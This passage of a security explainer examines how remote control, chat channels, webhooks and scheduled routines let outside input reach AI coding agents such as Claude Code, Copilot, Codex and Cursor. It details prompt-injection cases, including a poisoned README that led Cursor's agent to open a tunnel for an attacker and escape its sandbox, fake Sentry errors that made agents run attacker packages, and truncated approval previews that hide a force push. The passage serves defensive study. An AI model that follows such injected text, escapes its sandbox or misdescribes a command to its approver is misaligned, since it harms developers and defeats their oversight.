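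Forever's test only opened the Calculator program, but a real attacker could have launched any program with the developer's privileges. The attack doesn't work every time because it depends on how the model behaves, and Help Net Security gives no success rate. More generally, a sandbox can't contain an agent that can switch it off. In this case, the main remaining check was the developer's keypress, and the developer saw a different description of the action from the one the agent read.

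In Copilot, a page could report its own address to the application, which checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever used this to show GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form. The attack targeted the developer's password, but the false address appeared in the agent's list of open tabs, so an agent checking which page it was on would have got the wrong answer too.

The attacks on Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop start with a malicious project. The developer asks the assistant to set it up according to the README, and the assistant offers a link to an HTML file in the project. If the developer clicks it, the file opens in the built-in browser and starts reading the disk, with nothing visible on the screen.

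VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to limit a local page to its project folder, but the limit didn't apply to web workers, scripts a page can run in the background. Codex had no folder limit. On Forever's machine, the attack collected SSH keys, `.env` files and npm tokens and sent them out.

In this attack, the model passes on the link but makes no tool call to read the stolen files, so rules about which files the agent may read would not have stopped the theft. Reading files can do as much harm as running commands, because an attacker who steals a cloud login can use it from another machine, where the developer's approval prompts don't apply.

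Local web servers posed a similar risk to developers before editors had agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports that OX Security found two VS Code extensions, Live Server and Microsoft's Live Preview, whose servers let a malicious web page steal files while the server was running. OX's February report still described Live Server, which has over 72 million downloads, as unpatched. Microsoft had quietly fixed Live Preview the previous September. Both flaws also affected Cursor and Windsurf, which are built on VS Code. A developer who turns off every agent listener may still have one of these servers running.

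Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, advises teams using the two assistants without a fix to look up the trusted projects in each machine's configuration file and check those projects' HTML files for the pattern Forever describes. This check can find a malicious file already on the disk, but it doesn't protect a developer who later downloads a new project and clicks the link the assistant offers.

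## How can a phone or browser steer an agent on a developer's machine?

Vendors have mostly let a phone or browser steer an agent by having the agent connect out to the vendor's servers and collect messages there. A listener on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, so a developer who is away from that machine can't use it to answer an approval prompt from a phone. Opening the listener to the internet would solve this, but it would also let strangers try to connect.

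Claude Code's version is Remote Control, which launched in February 2026 as a research preview for Max plan subscribers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Remote Control feature brings Claude Code to mobile devices*. It now works on every paid plan, but Team and Enterprise customers have to enable it first.

### A Remote Control session from start to finish

Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes the route a message takes.

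1. The developer runs `claude remote-control` in a project folder. If they haven't trusted the folder yet, Claude Code asks about that, and the first time it also asks them to confirm that they want Remote Control at all.
2. Claude Code registers with Anthropic's API under the developer's claude.ai login. It displays a web address and, on request, a QR code.
3. Claude Code polls the API, which means it keeps asking whether there is any work.
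4. The developer opens the address on a phone or in another browser and types a message. Anthropic's servers pass it to the laptop over a streaming connection.
5. The agent runs its usual loop on the laptop, with the laptop's files, tools, MCP servers and project settings.
6. Replies, tool activity and permission prompts travel back the same way, and the developer can answer the prompts from the phone.

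The phone can send control messages as well as tasks. It can stop a background task, change the model and, through `/config` in the mobile app, change some of Claude Code's settings. It can also attach files, which Claude Code downloads to the laptop. Some commands, including `/plugin`, work only at the terminal. A line that starts with `!` runs directly as a shell command when typed in the terminal, but arrives as an ordinary message when sent from a phone. The sender can still ask the agent to run the command, subject to the session's permissions.

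### The account becomes the gate

Remote Control makes only outbound HTTPS requests from the laptop and opens no inbound port, so the developer doesn't need to change a router or firewall. Attackers routinely scan the internet for open ports, but neither they nor a web page that probes 127.0.0.1 would find a Remote Control listener.

While a Remote Control session is connected, anyone who can act as the developer on claude.ai can reach a shell on the laptop. Without Remote Control, a stolen claude.ai login exposes the developer's chats and whatever they have connected to the account. During a session, it may also expose the project's source code, SSH keys and cloud credentials, depending on what the agent can do on the laptop.

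The developer also has to trust the relay. TLS encrypts the traffic between each device and Anthropic, but the two connections meet at Anthropic's servers, so an intruder with enough control there could in principle read or insert messages. Remote Control uses several short-lived credentials, each for one purpose, which limits what someone gains by stealing one. It also doesn't accept API keys or the long-lived tokens that developers create with `claude setup-token`, often for build servers, so a token leaked in a build log doesn't give access to this channel.

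While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the session transcript to keep devices in sync and to restore the session after a network failure. The transcript consists of the developer's messages, Claude's responses and the tool activity. The model already receives this text in an ordinary session, but with Remote Control, another device signed in to the developer's account can also open the conversation, including anything sensitive the agent printed. Organizations with Anthropic's Zero Data Retention arrangement or its HIPAA configuration can't enable the feature.

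The documentation has become clearer about what stays on the developer's machine. In May, Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* said "nothing moves to the cloud" because Claude kept running locally. The November version says only that code execution and filesystem access stay on the machine, and it describes the stored transcript. The older sentence was easy to misread, but the new wording doesn't show that the feature itself changed.

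### When the connection opens

A developer can start Remote Control with `claude remote-control`, with the `--remote-control` flag on a normal session, or with `/remote-control` in an open session. If auto-connect is on, every interactive session connects as it starts. Otherwise, Remote Control stays off until the developer starts it.

The auto-connect setting can be `true`, `false` or `default`. The `default` value follows the organization's default if there is one and otherwise "Claude Code's current default", which a later version could change. A developer who wants to start each connection by hand can choose `false`, although an organization's managed `true` overrides that choice. The separate `disableRemoteControl` setting turns the whole feature off.

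A settings file in the repository can turn auto-connect off, even when managed settings set it to `true`, but Claude Code ignores a `true` in the repository's file. Anyone who can change the repository can change that file, so if Claude Code accepted `true`, one commit could connect the sessions of everyone who works on the project. A `false` can only slightly inconvenience them. Connecting the sessions would put transcripts on Anthropic's servers and make each laptop's security depend on that of its owner's claude.ai login. It wouldn't give the commit's author access, since each session appears only in the account of the developer who runs it.

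`claude remote-control` starts a server that waits for connections and can create sessions on request, so a phone can start new work as well as steer what is already running. According to Anthropic's May documentation, the server by default allows up to 32 sessions at once, all in the same folder, with sandboxing off. A developer can instead give each session its own git worktree (a separate checkout of the repository) or start the server with `--spawn session`, which serves one session and rejects further connections.

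By November, developers had to turn on sandboxing for these sessions in a settings file. The server won't start if the developer puts a flag such as `--settings` before `remote-control`, because it wouldn't pass that flag on to the sessions it creates. This precaution is useful because the file named by the flag might contain the developer's deny rules.

A connection can last longer than the developer wanted. If the laptop sleeps, Claude Code reconnects when the laptop wakes. A connected interactive session shows `/rc active` in the terminal, unless the window is too narrow.

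### Messages between sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced cross-session messaging, which lets an agent in one session write to the same developer's other sessions (Anthropic, 2026). For example, an agent that has changed a database schema might warn the agent working on the code that uses it. Messaging is on by default in supported versions, and an agent can send a message without the developer asking.

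Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains that messages between sessions on one machine use a local socket or named pipe and never pass through Anthropic's servers. Messages to another machine go through those servers and arrive over that machine's Remote Control connection. A developer who runs Remote Control on a laptop and a desktop has therefore also connected the agents on the two machines to each other.

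The sender here is a model, and it may have read hostile text. For example, a poisoned ticket could cause one session to send a second session a request to edit a deployment script, and the second session might have access that the first one lacks. Anthropic limits this risk in two ways, one stronger than the other.

The harness enforces some of the limits. It tells the receiving model that the message came from another session, doesn't execute any slash command in the text, and doesn't accept the message as an answer to a permission prompt. The receiving session's permissions still apply. Other limits are instructions to the model, which a successful injection could overcome. They tell it never to change configuration because another session asked, and never to ask another session for something that its own session blocked.

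The setting `crossSessionInbound` determines whether a session accepts, holds or refuses incoming messages. If nobody has set it, Claude Code compares the permission modes of the two sessions:

| Receiving session | Sender doesn't identify itself as bypassing prompts | Sender identifies itself as bypassing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Uses permission checks | Delivers the message | Holds it for approval |
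| Bypasses permission prompts | Holds it for approval | Delivers the message |

Auto mode counts as using permission checks, so two sessions in auto mode can exchange messages without a person approving the delivery. The classifier reviews only what the receiving agent then tries to do.

The local socket has the kind of protection that some servers in the previous section lacked. Other users on a shared machine can't send messages to it. On macOS and Linux, though, a program running as the developer can send one without a token, and under the rules in the table, a session that uses permission checks will normally accept it.

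The developer can set `isolatePeerMachines` to require approval before each message is sent to another machine, even in the mode that bypasses other prompts. As with auto-connect, a project file can tighten this setting but not loosen it.

### What Trusted Devices adds

Normally, a browser signed in to the developer's account can steer their Remote Control sessions. Anthropic's Trusted Devices, still in beta in November, also requires the browser, phone or desktop app to have its own enrolled credential and the user's sign-in to be no more than 18 hours old. After 18 hours, the user can renew the sign-in with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey instead of signing in again.

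Trusted Devices is off by default. Developers on individual plans can turn it on for themselves, while on Team and Enterprise plans an Owner turns it on for everybody.

Suppose malware on a developer's home computer copies the cookie that keeps a browser signed in to claude.ai. An attacker loads the cookie into a browser elsewhere while the developer's work laptop has a Remote Control session open.

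| What the thief tries | Without Trusted Devices | With Trusted Devices on before the session started |
|---|---|---|
| Read the session transcript | Works | Fails, because the browser isn't enrolled |
| Send the agent a task | Works, and the agent acts on the laptop | Fails |
| Approve a command the agent wants to run | Works | Fails |
| Enroll the new browser | Not necessary | Normally requires a fresh, full sign-in |
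| Read ordinary Claude chats | Works | Still works |

Without the extra check, approval prompts offer little protection against this thief, who can send a request and then approve the resulting command. The developer might notice the unfamiliar messages, but only if they are looking at the terminal.

The right-hand column depends on the theft happening some time after the last full sign-in. Anthropic offers enrollment "shortly after" a full sign-in, so a cookie stolen within that period may be more useful to an attacker. Trusted Devices also isn't designed to stop an attacker who controls the enrolled computer and can use its browser. Someone who picks up an unlocked, enrolled phone may see no further prompt if the last sign-in was that morning. The owner of a lost phone can revoke its credential from their account settings.

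The setting doesn't protect sessions that were already running when someone turned it on. A developer who enables it because they suspect a theft should also end every open Remote Control session, or the thief may still be able to use one.

### Copilot, Codex and Dispatch

Other products use much the same arrangement. GitHub's *Remote control CLI sessions on web and mobile in public preview* (2026) announced a preview of remote control for Copilot's command-line tool in April 2026. A month later, *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) announced support for VS Code, JetBrains editors and projects hosted outside GitHub. Codex became accessible from the ChatGPT phone app in May. Anthropic also offers Dispatch, which lets a developer send a task from the Claude mobile app to Claude Desktop on their computer.

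| Question | Copilot remote control | Codex remote access | Dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send? | The developer, from GitHub's website or mobile app | The developer, from ChatGPT on a phone or from another Codex app | The developer, from the Claude mobile app |
| What is the gate? | The GitHub account that started the session | The same ChatGPT account and workspace, with a setup step for each phone | Pairing between the mobile app and Claude Desktop |
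| Where does the agent run? | The machine where the session started | A Mac or Windows PC, or a server that it reaches over SSH | The machine running Claude Desktop |
| What authority does it have? | Whatever the command-line session has | The host's files, credentials, plugins and, if enabled, its browser and desktop apps | Whatever the Desktop session has |
| Does a person approve actions? | When Copilot asks, from either device | When Codex asks, including from the phone | Depends on the Desktop session's permission mode |

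Copilot is the most similar to Remote Control. It polls GitHub for commands and sends GitHub the conversation, tool events and permission requests. The terminal and the remote screen both stay active, and Copilot accepts the first answer to each permission request from either one. Someone who stole the developer's GitHub login could therefore approve a command before the developer had finished reading it. The remote screen doesn't accept slash commands such as `/allow-all`, but it can switch the session's mode.

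Remote control in Copilot is off until the developer enters `/remote on` or changes a personal setting. GitHub notes that resuming a session turns remote control back on if it was on before. Even with remote control off, Copilot copies sessions to the developer's GitHub account by default, so someone who breaks into that account can read the sessions but can't give the agent instructions. If a developer gets Copilot through an organization, the organization has to permit both remote control and syncing.

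Codex lets the phone use more of the host machine. As of June, OpenAI's *Remote connections* lists the host's plugins, signed-in websites and desktop apps among the things a remote task may use. Turning on Computer Use, which lets Codex operate the screen, extends the phone's reach well beyond a code folder. The phone receives terminal output, diffs and screenshots. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns users to pair only devices they own and trust.

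To connect a phone, the developer starts setup in the Codex app on the computer, scans a QR code, and completes any multi-factor login the account requires. This suggests that a stolen ChatGPT cookie would not be enough to add a new phone. But a computer that accepts remote control can also control another machine and run tasks on servers over SSH, so someone who takes over one connected device may be able to reach several others.

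Anthropic recommends Dispatch for handing over a new task and Remote Control for steering one already in progress. A Dispatch message can start a Desktop session by itself, so the developer doesn't need to have left an agent running. Pairing the phone with the desktop app makes this possible, so it deserves the same care as starting a Remote Control server.

### NomShub: an agent that let in a stranger

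In all these products, the developer's own account is supposed to keep strangers out. *NomShub* (Vikkii and Rousseau, April 2026) describes an attack on the Cursor editor in which injected text got the agent to authorize the attacker's account instead.

Cursor included a tunnel program that lets a developer reach their machine from elsewhere. Like Remote Control, it connects outwards to a relay, in this case run by Microsoft, and it uses a GitHub login to control access. An attacker hid instructions in a repository's README, in what looked like a setup guide. When the developer asked Cursor's agent to set up the project, the agent followed the hidden instructions, started a tunnel and sent the attacker the code needed to authorize a GitHub account for the tunnel. The attacker then had a shell with the developer's privileges, and commands sent through it bypassed the agent's approval checks.

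Two weaknesses let the agent get past Cursor's limits. The check on shell commands tracked external programs but missed commands built into the shell, such as `cd`. The macOS sandbox behind it allowed writes anywhere in the user's home folder, not just in the project. The agent could therefore alter a file that runs whenever a new shell opens, keeping the attacker's script on the machine after the agent finished.

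Such an intrusion is also hard to spot. The tunnel opens no inbound port, so a company scanning its own network for open ports wouldn't find it. The program is validly signed, and its traffic resembles ordinary developer activity on Microsoft's cloud.

The flaws look serious, but some of the claims about them are overstated. Vikkii and Rousseau write that the attack requires only opening the repository, and SecurityWeek's *Cursor AI Vulnerability Exposed Developer Devices* repeats this. In their own example, however, the developer also asks the agent to set up the project. They call the sandbox escape 100% reliable but don't report how often the model followed the README's instructions. Their employer, the security company Straiker, later labeled NomShub "Seen in the wild" in *The Enterprise's Highest-Risk Deployment*. The original disclosure names no victim, and the real intrusions it cites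 were by a Chinese espionage group that used VS Code tunnels without a coding agent.

Cursor's response is known mainly from Vikkii and Rousseau's account. They reported the problem on February 2, Cursor acknowledged it on April 1, and version 3.0 came out the next day with a fix for the sandbox escape. Cursor rated the escape as high severity and paid a bounty. The previous December, a Cursor engineer had written on the company's forum that "We do not support remote tunnels natively", although the tunnel program came with every installation. Vikkii and Rousseau also asked Cursor to require confirmation before any tunnel starts, but they don't report whether version 3.0 does so.

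Updating the editor prevents new break-ins by this route but doesn't necessarily remove an attacker who already has access. The tunnel remains usable while its process is running, its registration exists and the GitHub authorization is valid. Someone cleaning an affected machine would need to stop the process, delete the registration and revoke the authorization. They would also need to repair the altered startup file, or the next new shell could run the attacker's script again.

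The same trick would be harder with Remote Control, because a session registers under the claude.ai account that the laptop is already using. If injected text started a session, it would appear in the developer's account. The attacker would still need access to that account or a way to sign the laptop in to a different one.

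## How do chat messages and webhooks enter a running session?

Remote Control accepts messages only from devices signed in to the developer's own account. A build server reporting a failed test, or a developer writing from Telegram, must use another route. Claude Code provides one through a feature that Anthropic calls channels. In this narrower sense, a channel is an MCP server that pushes events into an open session.

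Most MCP servers send data only when the model calls one of their tools, whereas a channel server can send text that nobody in the session asked for. The feature is still a research preview, and Anthropic includes plugins for Telegram, Discord and iMessage. Events arrive only while the session is open, so a developer who wants to reach the agent overnight has to leave it running. (Mentioning Claude in Slack starts a new cloud session instead.)

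Claude Code starts the channel server as a child process on the developer's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The Telegram and Discord plugins poll the chat platform for new messages, so they don't need an open port. A webhook receiver instead listens on a local port for the HTTP requests that services send when something happens.

### One build-failure alert

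Anthropic's *Channels reference*, from May 2026, includes a short program that receives webhooks. A build-failure alert takes this route:

1. The developer starts Claude Code with the receiver enabled. Claude Code launches the receiver, which declares a capability named `claude/channel`, and begins listening for its events. The receiver also supplies instructions that tell the model what events to expect and whether to reply.
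2. The receiver opens port 8788 on 127.0.0.1.
3. A program sends it a request whose body reads "build failed on main", followed by a link to the failed run.
4. The receiver copies the whole body into a notification and passes it to Claude Code.
5. Claude Code puts the text into the conversation, inside a tag that names the receiver and gives the path and method of the request.
6. The model starts a turn. It might read the log, open the failing test and edit the code, subject to the session's permission mode.

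The terminal shows the event as a one-line summary. The alert is more useful in a running session than in a new one because the agent may already have the relevant files open and the developer's earlier debugging in its context.

If the session hasn't enabled the receiver as a channel, Claude Code drops the event without an error, and the build server may still get an "ok" from the receiver. Events that arrive while the agent is busy reach it together on the next turn.

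The May example doesn't check who sent the request. Listening on 127.0.0.1 keeps other computers out, but local programs can still push text into the session, and so can web pages in many browsers.

A longer example on the same page accepts only requests with an `X-Sender` header set to `dev`. This check stops an ordinary web page but not local software, which can add the header. Anthropic presents the check as a stand-in for real verification of the sender's identity.

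A build service in the cloud can't reach 127.0.0.1 either. The developer has to run a tunnel or another forwarding program, which may expose the receiver to the whole internet while making every request look local. The receiver then needs proof of who sent each request, such as a signature made with a shared secret, which many services can add to their webhooks.

### Getting onto the list

A chat message must pass several checks before it enters a running session. The developer must name the channel server with the `--channels` flag when starting the session. Listing the server in the project's `.mcp.json` file is not enough, so a commit to the repository can't turn on a channel by itself.

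The plugin must also be on an approved list, which Anthropic maintains unless an organization uses its own. Team and Enterprise organizations have to enable the feature first. A developer who writes a channel server can bypass the list with `--dangerously-load-development-channels`, after accepting a full-screen warning. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores this flag in headless runs, where it can't show the warning.

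These checks cover the software that carries the message. To control who can send one, each approved plugin keeps an allowlist of senders and silently drops messages from anyone else. For Telegram, the developer builds the list by pairing:

1. The developer creates a Telegram bot, gives its token to the plugin, and sends the bot any message.
2. The bot replies with a pairing code.
3. In the Claude Code session, the developer enters `/telegram:access pair` and the code, which adds their Telegram user ID to the allowlist.
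4. The developer changes the access policy so that only accounts on the list can send messages.

A pairing code has no effect until someone approves it in the session. A stranger who finds the bot before the developer locks it down may also get a code, so the developer should not enter a code that somebody else sends them.

The iMessage plugin doesn't require the developer to pair. It finds the developer's own addresses in the Messages database and automatically lets through messages from them. Anyone who can send messages as the developer, for example from a borrowed phone, can therefore get messages through without pairing.

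The allowlist must identify the sender rather than the chat. Suppose a developer adds the bot to a Telegram group of 30 colleagues, where each message includes both a sender ID and a group ID. If the server checks the group ID, one entry lets all 30 people, and anyone who joins later, give tasks to an agent on the developer's laptop. Checking the sender ID lets the developer use the bot in the group while the server drops everyone else's messages. The mistake is easy to miss in testing because the two IDs are the same in a private Telegram chat with the bot.

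### How OpenClaw controls the same chats

OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent whose control page leaked its gateway token, can also take instructions from Telegram. It has four policies for direct messages, and the default is `pairing`. The `allowlist` policy requires at least one sender ID, and `disabled` turns direct messages off. The `open` policy lets anyone on Telegram who finds or guesses the bot's username give it commands, but the owner has to enter a wildcard to enable this policy.

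In groups, OpenClaw checks the group and the sender separately. For a bot with one owner, it recommends putting the owner's user ID on the sender list and the group's ID on the group list. Its example also makes the bot ignore group messages that don't mention it. The mention rule reduces noise but doesn't restrict access, since any member can mention the bot.

ClawCentral's *Telegram (Bot API)*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, recommends listing numeric user IDs in an allowlist rather than relying on past pairings. The configuration file then records who has access. Numeric IDs are also safer than usernames, because someone else can claim a username after its owner changes it or gives it up.

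OpenClaw and Claude Code assign messages to sessions differently. As of January, according to *Telegram (Bot API)* (2026), another copy of the documentation, OpenClaw's direct messages shared the agent's main session, while each group had its own, which kept group text out of the owner's private conversation. Claude Code puts events from every enabled channel in the one open session, so a hostile webhook can affect how the agent handles the developer's next Telegram message unless the developer runs separate sessions.

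### Approving a command from a chat app

When a tool call needs approval, the session waits, which is a problem if the developer is on a train. A channel server that declares a further capability, `claude/channel/permission`, can relay the approval prompt to the chat:

1. Claude Code opens the prompt in the terminal and generates a request ID.
2. It sends the server the ID, the name of the tool, a description of the call and a preview of its arguments.
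3. The server posts a message in the chat, and the developer replies with something like `yes kqmzt`.
4. The server checks the sender, recognizes the format, and sends a verdict to Claude Code without showing the reply to the model.
5. Claude Code applies the verdict if the ID matches an open prompt.

The terminal prompt stays open, and the first answer from either place closes the other prompt. The answer applies only to that one call. Prompts to trust a workspace or approve a new MCP server appear only in the terminal.

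The ID has five lowercase letters and never contains an "l", which looks like a "1" or a capital "I" on a phone. That leaves 25^5 = 9,765,625 possible IDs. Trying them all at one guess per second would take 113 days.

The server posts the ID in the chat, so in a group, any member can copy it into a reply without guessing. The ID links an answer to a particular prompt, so a late "yes" can't approve the wrong command. Only the sender check confirms that the developer trusts the approver. If a server looked for verdicts before checking the sender, any group member could approve a command.

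In a session with 100 prompts, the chance that any two share an ID is about 1 in 2,000. If two do, Claude Code ignores remote answers with that ID, and the developer has to answer at the terminal.

The same allowlist covers messages and approvals. If the developer adds a colleague to let them ask about the code, that colleague can also request a command and approve it. Anthropic advises listing only senders the developer trusts with that power.

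Relay also covers fewer actions now that auto mode is the default, because most calls no longer open a prompt for the server to relay. A Telegram message can therefore lead to a shell command that no person approves. Anthropic currently instructs developers to switch to Manual mode before testing relay.

A permission prompt can still open while nobody is watching, and without relay the session would wait for an answer. In November, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that denies the call and lets the agent continue.

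### What the approver can see

Suppose an agent proposes this command while the developer is away:

```bash
npm test -- tests/api/accounts.test.js tests/api/login.test.js tests/api/logout.test.js tests/api/orders.test.js tests/api/refunds.test.js tests/api/search.test.js tests/api/uploads.test.js && git push --force origin main
```

Most of the command runs tests, but the last part overwrites the main branch on the server. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code cut the preview to 200 characters, including the 12 that introduce the command in the preview's JSON format. The cut would have come inside the name of the last test file, so the developer would have seen seven tests and an ellipsis on the phone, but not the part that overwrites the branch.

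| Claude Code version | What the preview shows | What happens to this command |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.1.211 | The first 200 characters of the arguments | The force push is missing |
| 2.1.211 and later | Up to 3,500 characters of each argument, or the start and end of a longer one with a count of what is missing | The whole command is visible |

An attacker could still put something harmful in the middle of a very long command, but the count at least warns the approver, who can deny the call or read the full command at the terminal. Claude Code is stricter about the list of recently blocked calls in `/permissions`, where since October 30 users can't approve a call unless they can read it in full. Anthropic doesn't describe the same rule for relayed prompts.

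Version 2.1.211 also fixed a problem that affected short commands. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (Ishikawa, 2026) explains that earlier previews could contain invisible characters, lookalike quotation marks and characters that reverse the direction of text. The approver could then see something different from the command that would run. In August, Anthropic fixed a related flaw in the approval dialog, where tabs or invisible characters could hide part of a command.

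The description that accompanies the preview is less reliable because, for a shell command, the model normally writes it. Anthropic's May example posts this description in the chat without the preview, so a developer who copied the code might never see the command. An agent acting on injected instructions could describe the command above as "run the API tests". A chat bridge should show the preview as well.

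Previews also pass through the chat company's servers. Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code has masked the API keys and access tokens it recognizes, but it doesn't recognize every secret, and private-key blocks still go through unmasked.

Even a complete preview may not reveal what a call will do. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes how Wiz used symbolic links, files that redirect to other files, to mislead developers. In several of the assistants, the approval prompt showed a harmless settings file, but the edit would change the developer's SSH keys. Amazon, Google and Cursor released fixes. Anthropic didn't consider Claude Code's behavior a vulnerability, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision.

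That argument is harder to accept for relayed prompts, because a developer on a phone can't easily check where a file leads. They may also stop reading the prompts closely. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that repeated prompts can lead people to approve risky actions without reviewing them.

### When a trusted service forwards a stranger's words

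A sender check can confirm which account or service sent an event, but the text may come from someone else.

| Event | What the gate can confirm | Who may have written the text |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram message | It came from the developer's account | The developer, or the author of something they pasted |
| Build-failure alert | It came from the build service | Anyone whose branch name, commit message or test output it includes |
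| Error alert | It came from the error tracker | Anyone who can trigger an error or submit a fake one |

In June 2026, the security company Tenet showed how this works with Sentry, a widely used error tracker, and named the attack Agentjacking. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can take that key and submit a fake error, according to Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026).

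Tenet wrote its fake errors to look like Sentry's own troubleshooting advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetched the errors through Sentry's MCP server and followed the advice to run a software package that Tenet controlled. The package ran with the developer's privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that agents ran the package even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

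In Tenet's Agentjacking attack, a trusted service carried untrusted text, but the attack didn't use a channel. The agent retrieved the fake error from Sentry after the developer asked about it. If the developer had connected Sentry alerts to a webhook receiver, the fake error could have started a turn without that request. A check on the sender would have passed, because the alert would have come from Sentry.

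Tenet's figures show that the attack is practical, but they are weaker evidence of how many organizations are exposed. Tenet found 2,388 organizations with keys that accepted invented errors, but Sentry is designed to accept errors from unknown browsers, and a valid key doesn't show that the organization has connected an agent to Sentry. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet tested over 100 organizations and had an 85% success rate, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

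The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one string, which an attacker could presumably avoid by changing the wording. Sentry has a point about its own side, since it can't demand a secret from every visitor's browser or reliably tell an invented error from a real one.

Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, argues that the only place left to catch the attack is the agent's runtime. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent's process from connecting to arbitrary sites, which would make it harder for a malicious package to send stolen credentials to an attacker's server.

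A webhook receiver can also forward less text. The one in Anthropic's example copies the whole request into the session. A safer receiver would check that the build number is a number and the branch is one the team uses, then write its own sentence from those two values. The agent would still read untrusted text when it opened the build log, but a stranger could no longer word the alert that starts its turn.

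## How do schedules, API calls and repository events start an agent?

A webhook receiver can only reach a session that is already open. A developer who wants a report every Monday, or a proposed fix for an error at 3 a.m., needs something to start the agent. This can be a timer on the developer's own machine or a vendor's cloud service, which may also start the agent in response to HTTP requests and GitHub events.

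A timer starts the agent with a prompt the developer wrote in advance, so the timer alone doesn't let anyone new send the agent instructions. But the agent then reads whatever has arrived since the prompt was written, such as new issues, review comments or log lines, and usually nobody is watching.

### Timers on the developer's machine

In Claude Code, the `/loop` command repeats a prompt within an open session, for example to check every 20 minutes whether a build has finished. The harness waits until the agent is idle, then sends the prompt as the next turn of the same conversation, so hostile text from one round normally carries over to the next.

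If the developer runs `/loop` without a prompt, the agent follows a built-in one to continue unfinished work and deal with review comments and failed builds on the branch's pull request. The agent therefore reads reviewers' comments without the developer passing them on. Closing the terminal stops a loop, but moving the session to the background keeps it running. Anthropic makes recurring prompts expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

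A scheduled task in the Claude Desktop app starts a fresh session each time. It runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. If the computer is asleep for several scheduled runs, the app starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes, so a task meant for 9 a.m. may run at 11 p.m.

Each desktop task has its own permission mode, and a run that needs approval waits for an answer. To avoid delays, Anthropic suggests running a new task by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. Later runs skip most of those prompts, so an approval the developer gave when the input was harmless still applies if later input is hostile. The developer can see and revoke these approvals on the task's page.

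The app keeps each task's prompt in a file under `~/.claude/scheduled-tasks/`, and edits take effect on the next run. A program that can write to the developer's home folder could therefore leave instructions for a future session. The file doesn't contain the schedule or the working folder, so editing it wouldn't change when or where the task runs.

Developers can also use cron, the traditional scheduler on macOS and Linux, to start a headless run like the morning log summary described earlier. Cron doesn't need an open terminal or an app.

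| Timer | What must be running | While the laptop sleeps | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/loop` | A Claude Code session, in a terminal or in the background | Stops | After seven days at most |
| Desktop scheduled task | Claude Desktop | Skips runs, then catches up once | When the developer pauses or deletes it |
| cron and a headless command | The operating system | Skips runs | When the developer removes the entry |
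| Claude Code routine | Nothing on the developer's machine | Continues | When the developer pauses or deletes it |

### What a routine does

A routine is a saved Claude Code task that runs in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic now calls it a cloud scheduled task, but the API and the web address still use "routine", which is harder to confuse with desktop scheduled tasks. A routine has a prompt, one or more GitHub repositories, a cloud environment and a set of connectors. Connectors are the MCP connections on the developer's claude.ai account, for example to Slack or Google Drive.

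A schedule, an authenticated HTTP request or a GitHub event can start a routine, and one routine can have several of these triggers. As of November, a run on Anthropic's cloud goes like this:

1. The trigger fires, and Anthropic starts a new session in a fresh virtual machine.
2. The session clones each repository, normally from its default branch.
3. The model receives the saved prompt as its assignment.
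4. The agent works in auto mode, using the shell and any connectors in the routine.
5. It pushes its changes to a branch, and the developer can open the session later to read what happened.

When a pull request in the routine's first repository starts the run, the agent gets that repository at the pull request's latest commit. A review task needs the proposed code, but this also gives the agent the contributor's files. Filters can limit whose pull requests start a run, for example by requiring a label that maintainers add after looking at the pull request.

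A routine belongs to one person, and everything it does appears under that person's name. Its commits appear under the owner's GitHub account, and its Slack messages come from the owner's account there. A colleague who receives an odd request from a routine may therefore trust it as much as one the owner typed.

Anthropic includes all of the account's connectors in a new routine by default, and the agent can use them to write as well as read. If a developer had once connected Google Drive to ask about meeting notes, a nightly dependency check would also have access to Drive unless the developer removed that connector from the routine.

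### Two limits that moved in opposite directions

In April, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* stated that runs had no approval prompts. By November, runs started in auto mode. A run now stops and waits if an action matches one of the developer's "ask" rules, or if the classifier has blocked too many actions. The developer has to open the session to answer, so a run that stops overnight may wait until morning.

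Anthropic treats the saved prompt as text the user stored earlier, not as approval, so it can't lift one of the classifier's blocks the way a message typed during a session can. This seems sensible, because the user wrote the prompt before the agent had read that day's tickets.

The limit on which branches a routine can push to has weakened. In April, a routine could push only to branches whose names began with `claude/`, unless the developer lifted the restriction for that repository. In July, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* stated that a cloud session could push only to its current branch. In the November documentation, `claude/` is still the default prefix, but the prompt can direct the agent to another branch. The proxy between the session and GitHub rejects branch deletions and tags but no longer restricts which branches a push can update.

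Using the prefix is therefore only the agent's usual behavior, which injected text might change. A firm limit requires branch protection on GitHub, and even that depends on whose access the run uses. If the developer is an administrator who can bypass the rule, the routine normally can too.

### What can leave the cloud machine

Running in the cloud keeps the agent away from the developer's laptop, including its SSH keys and browser profiles. But every command run on the cloud machine can read the source code and any environment variables the developer has configured there.

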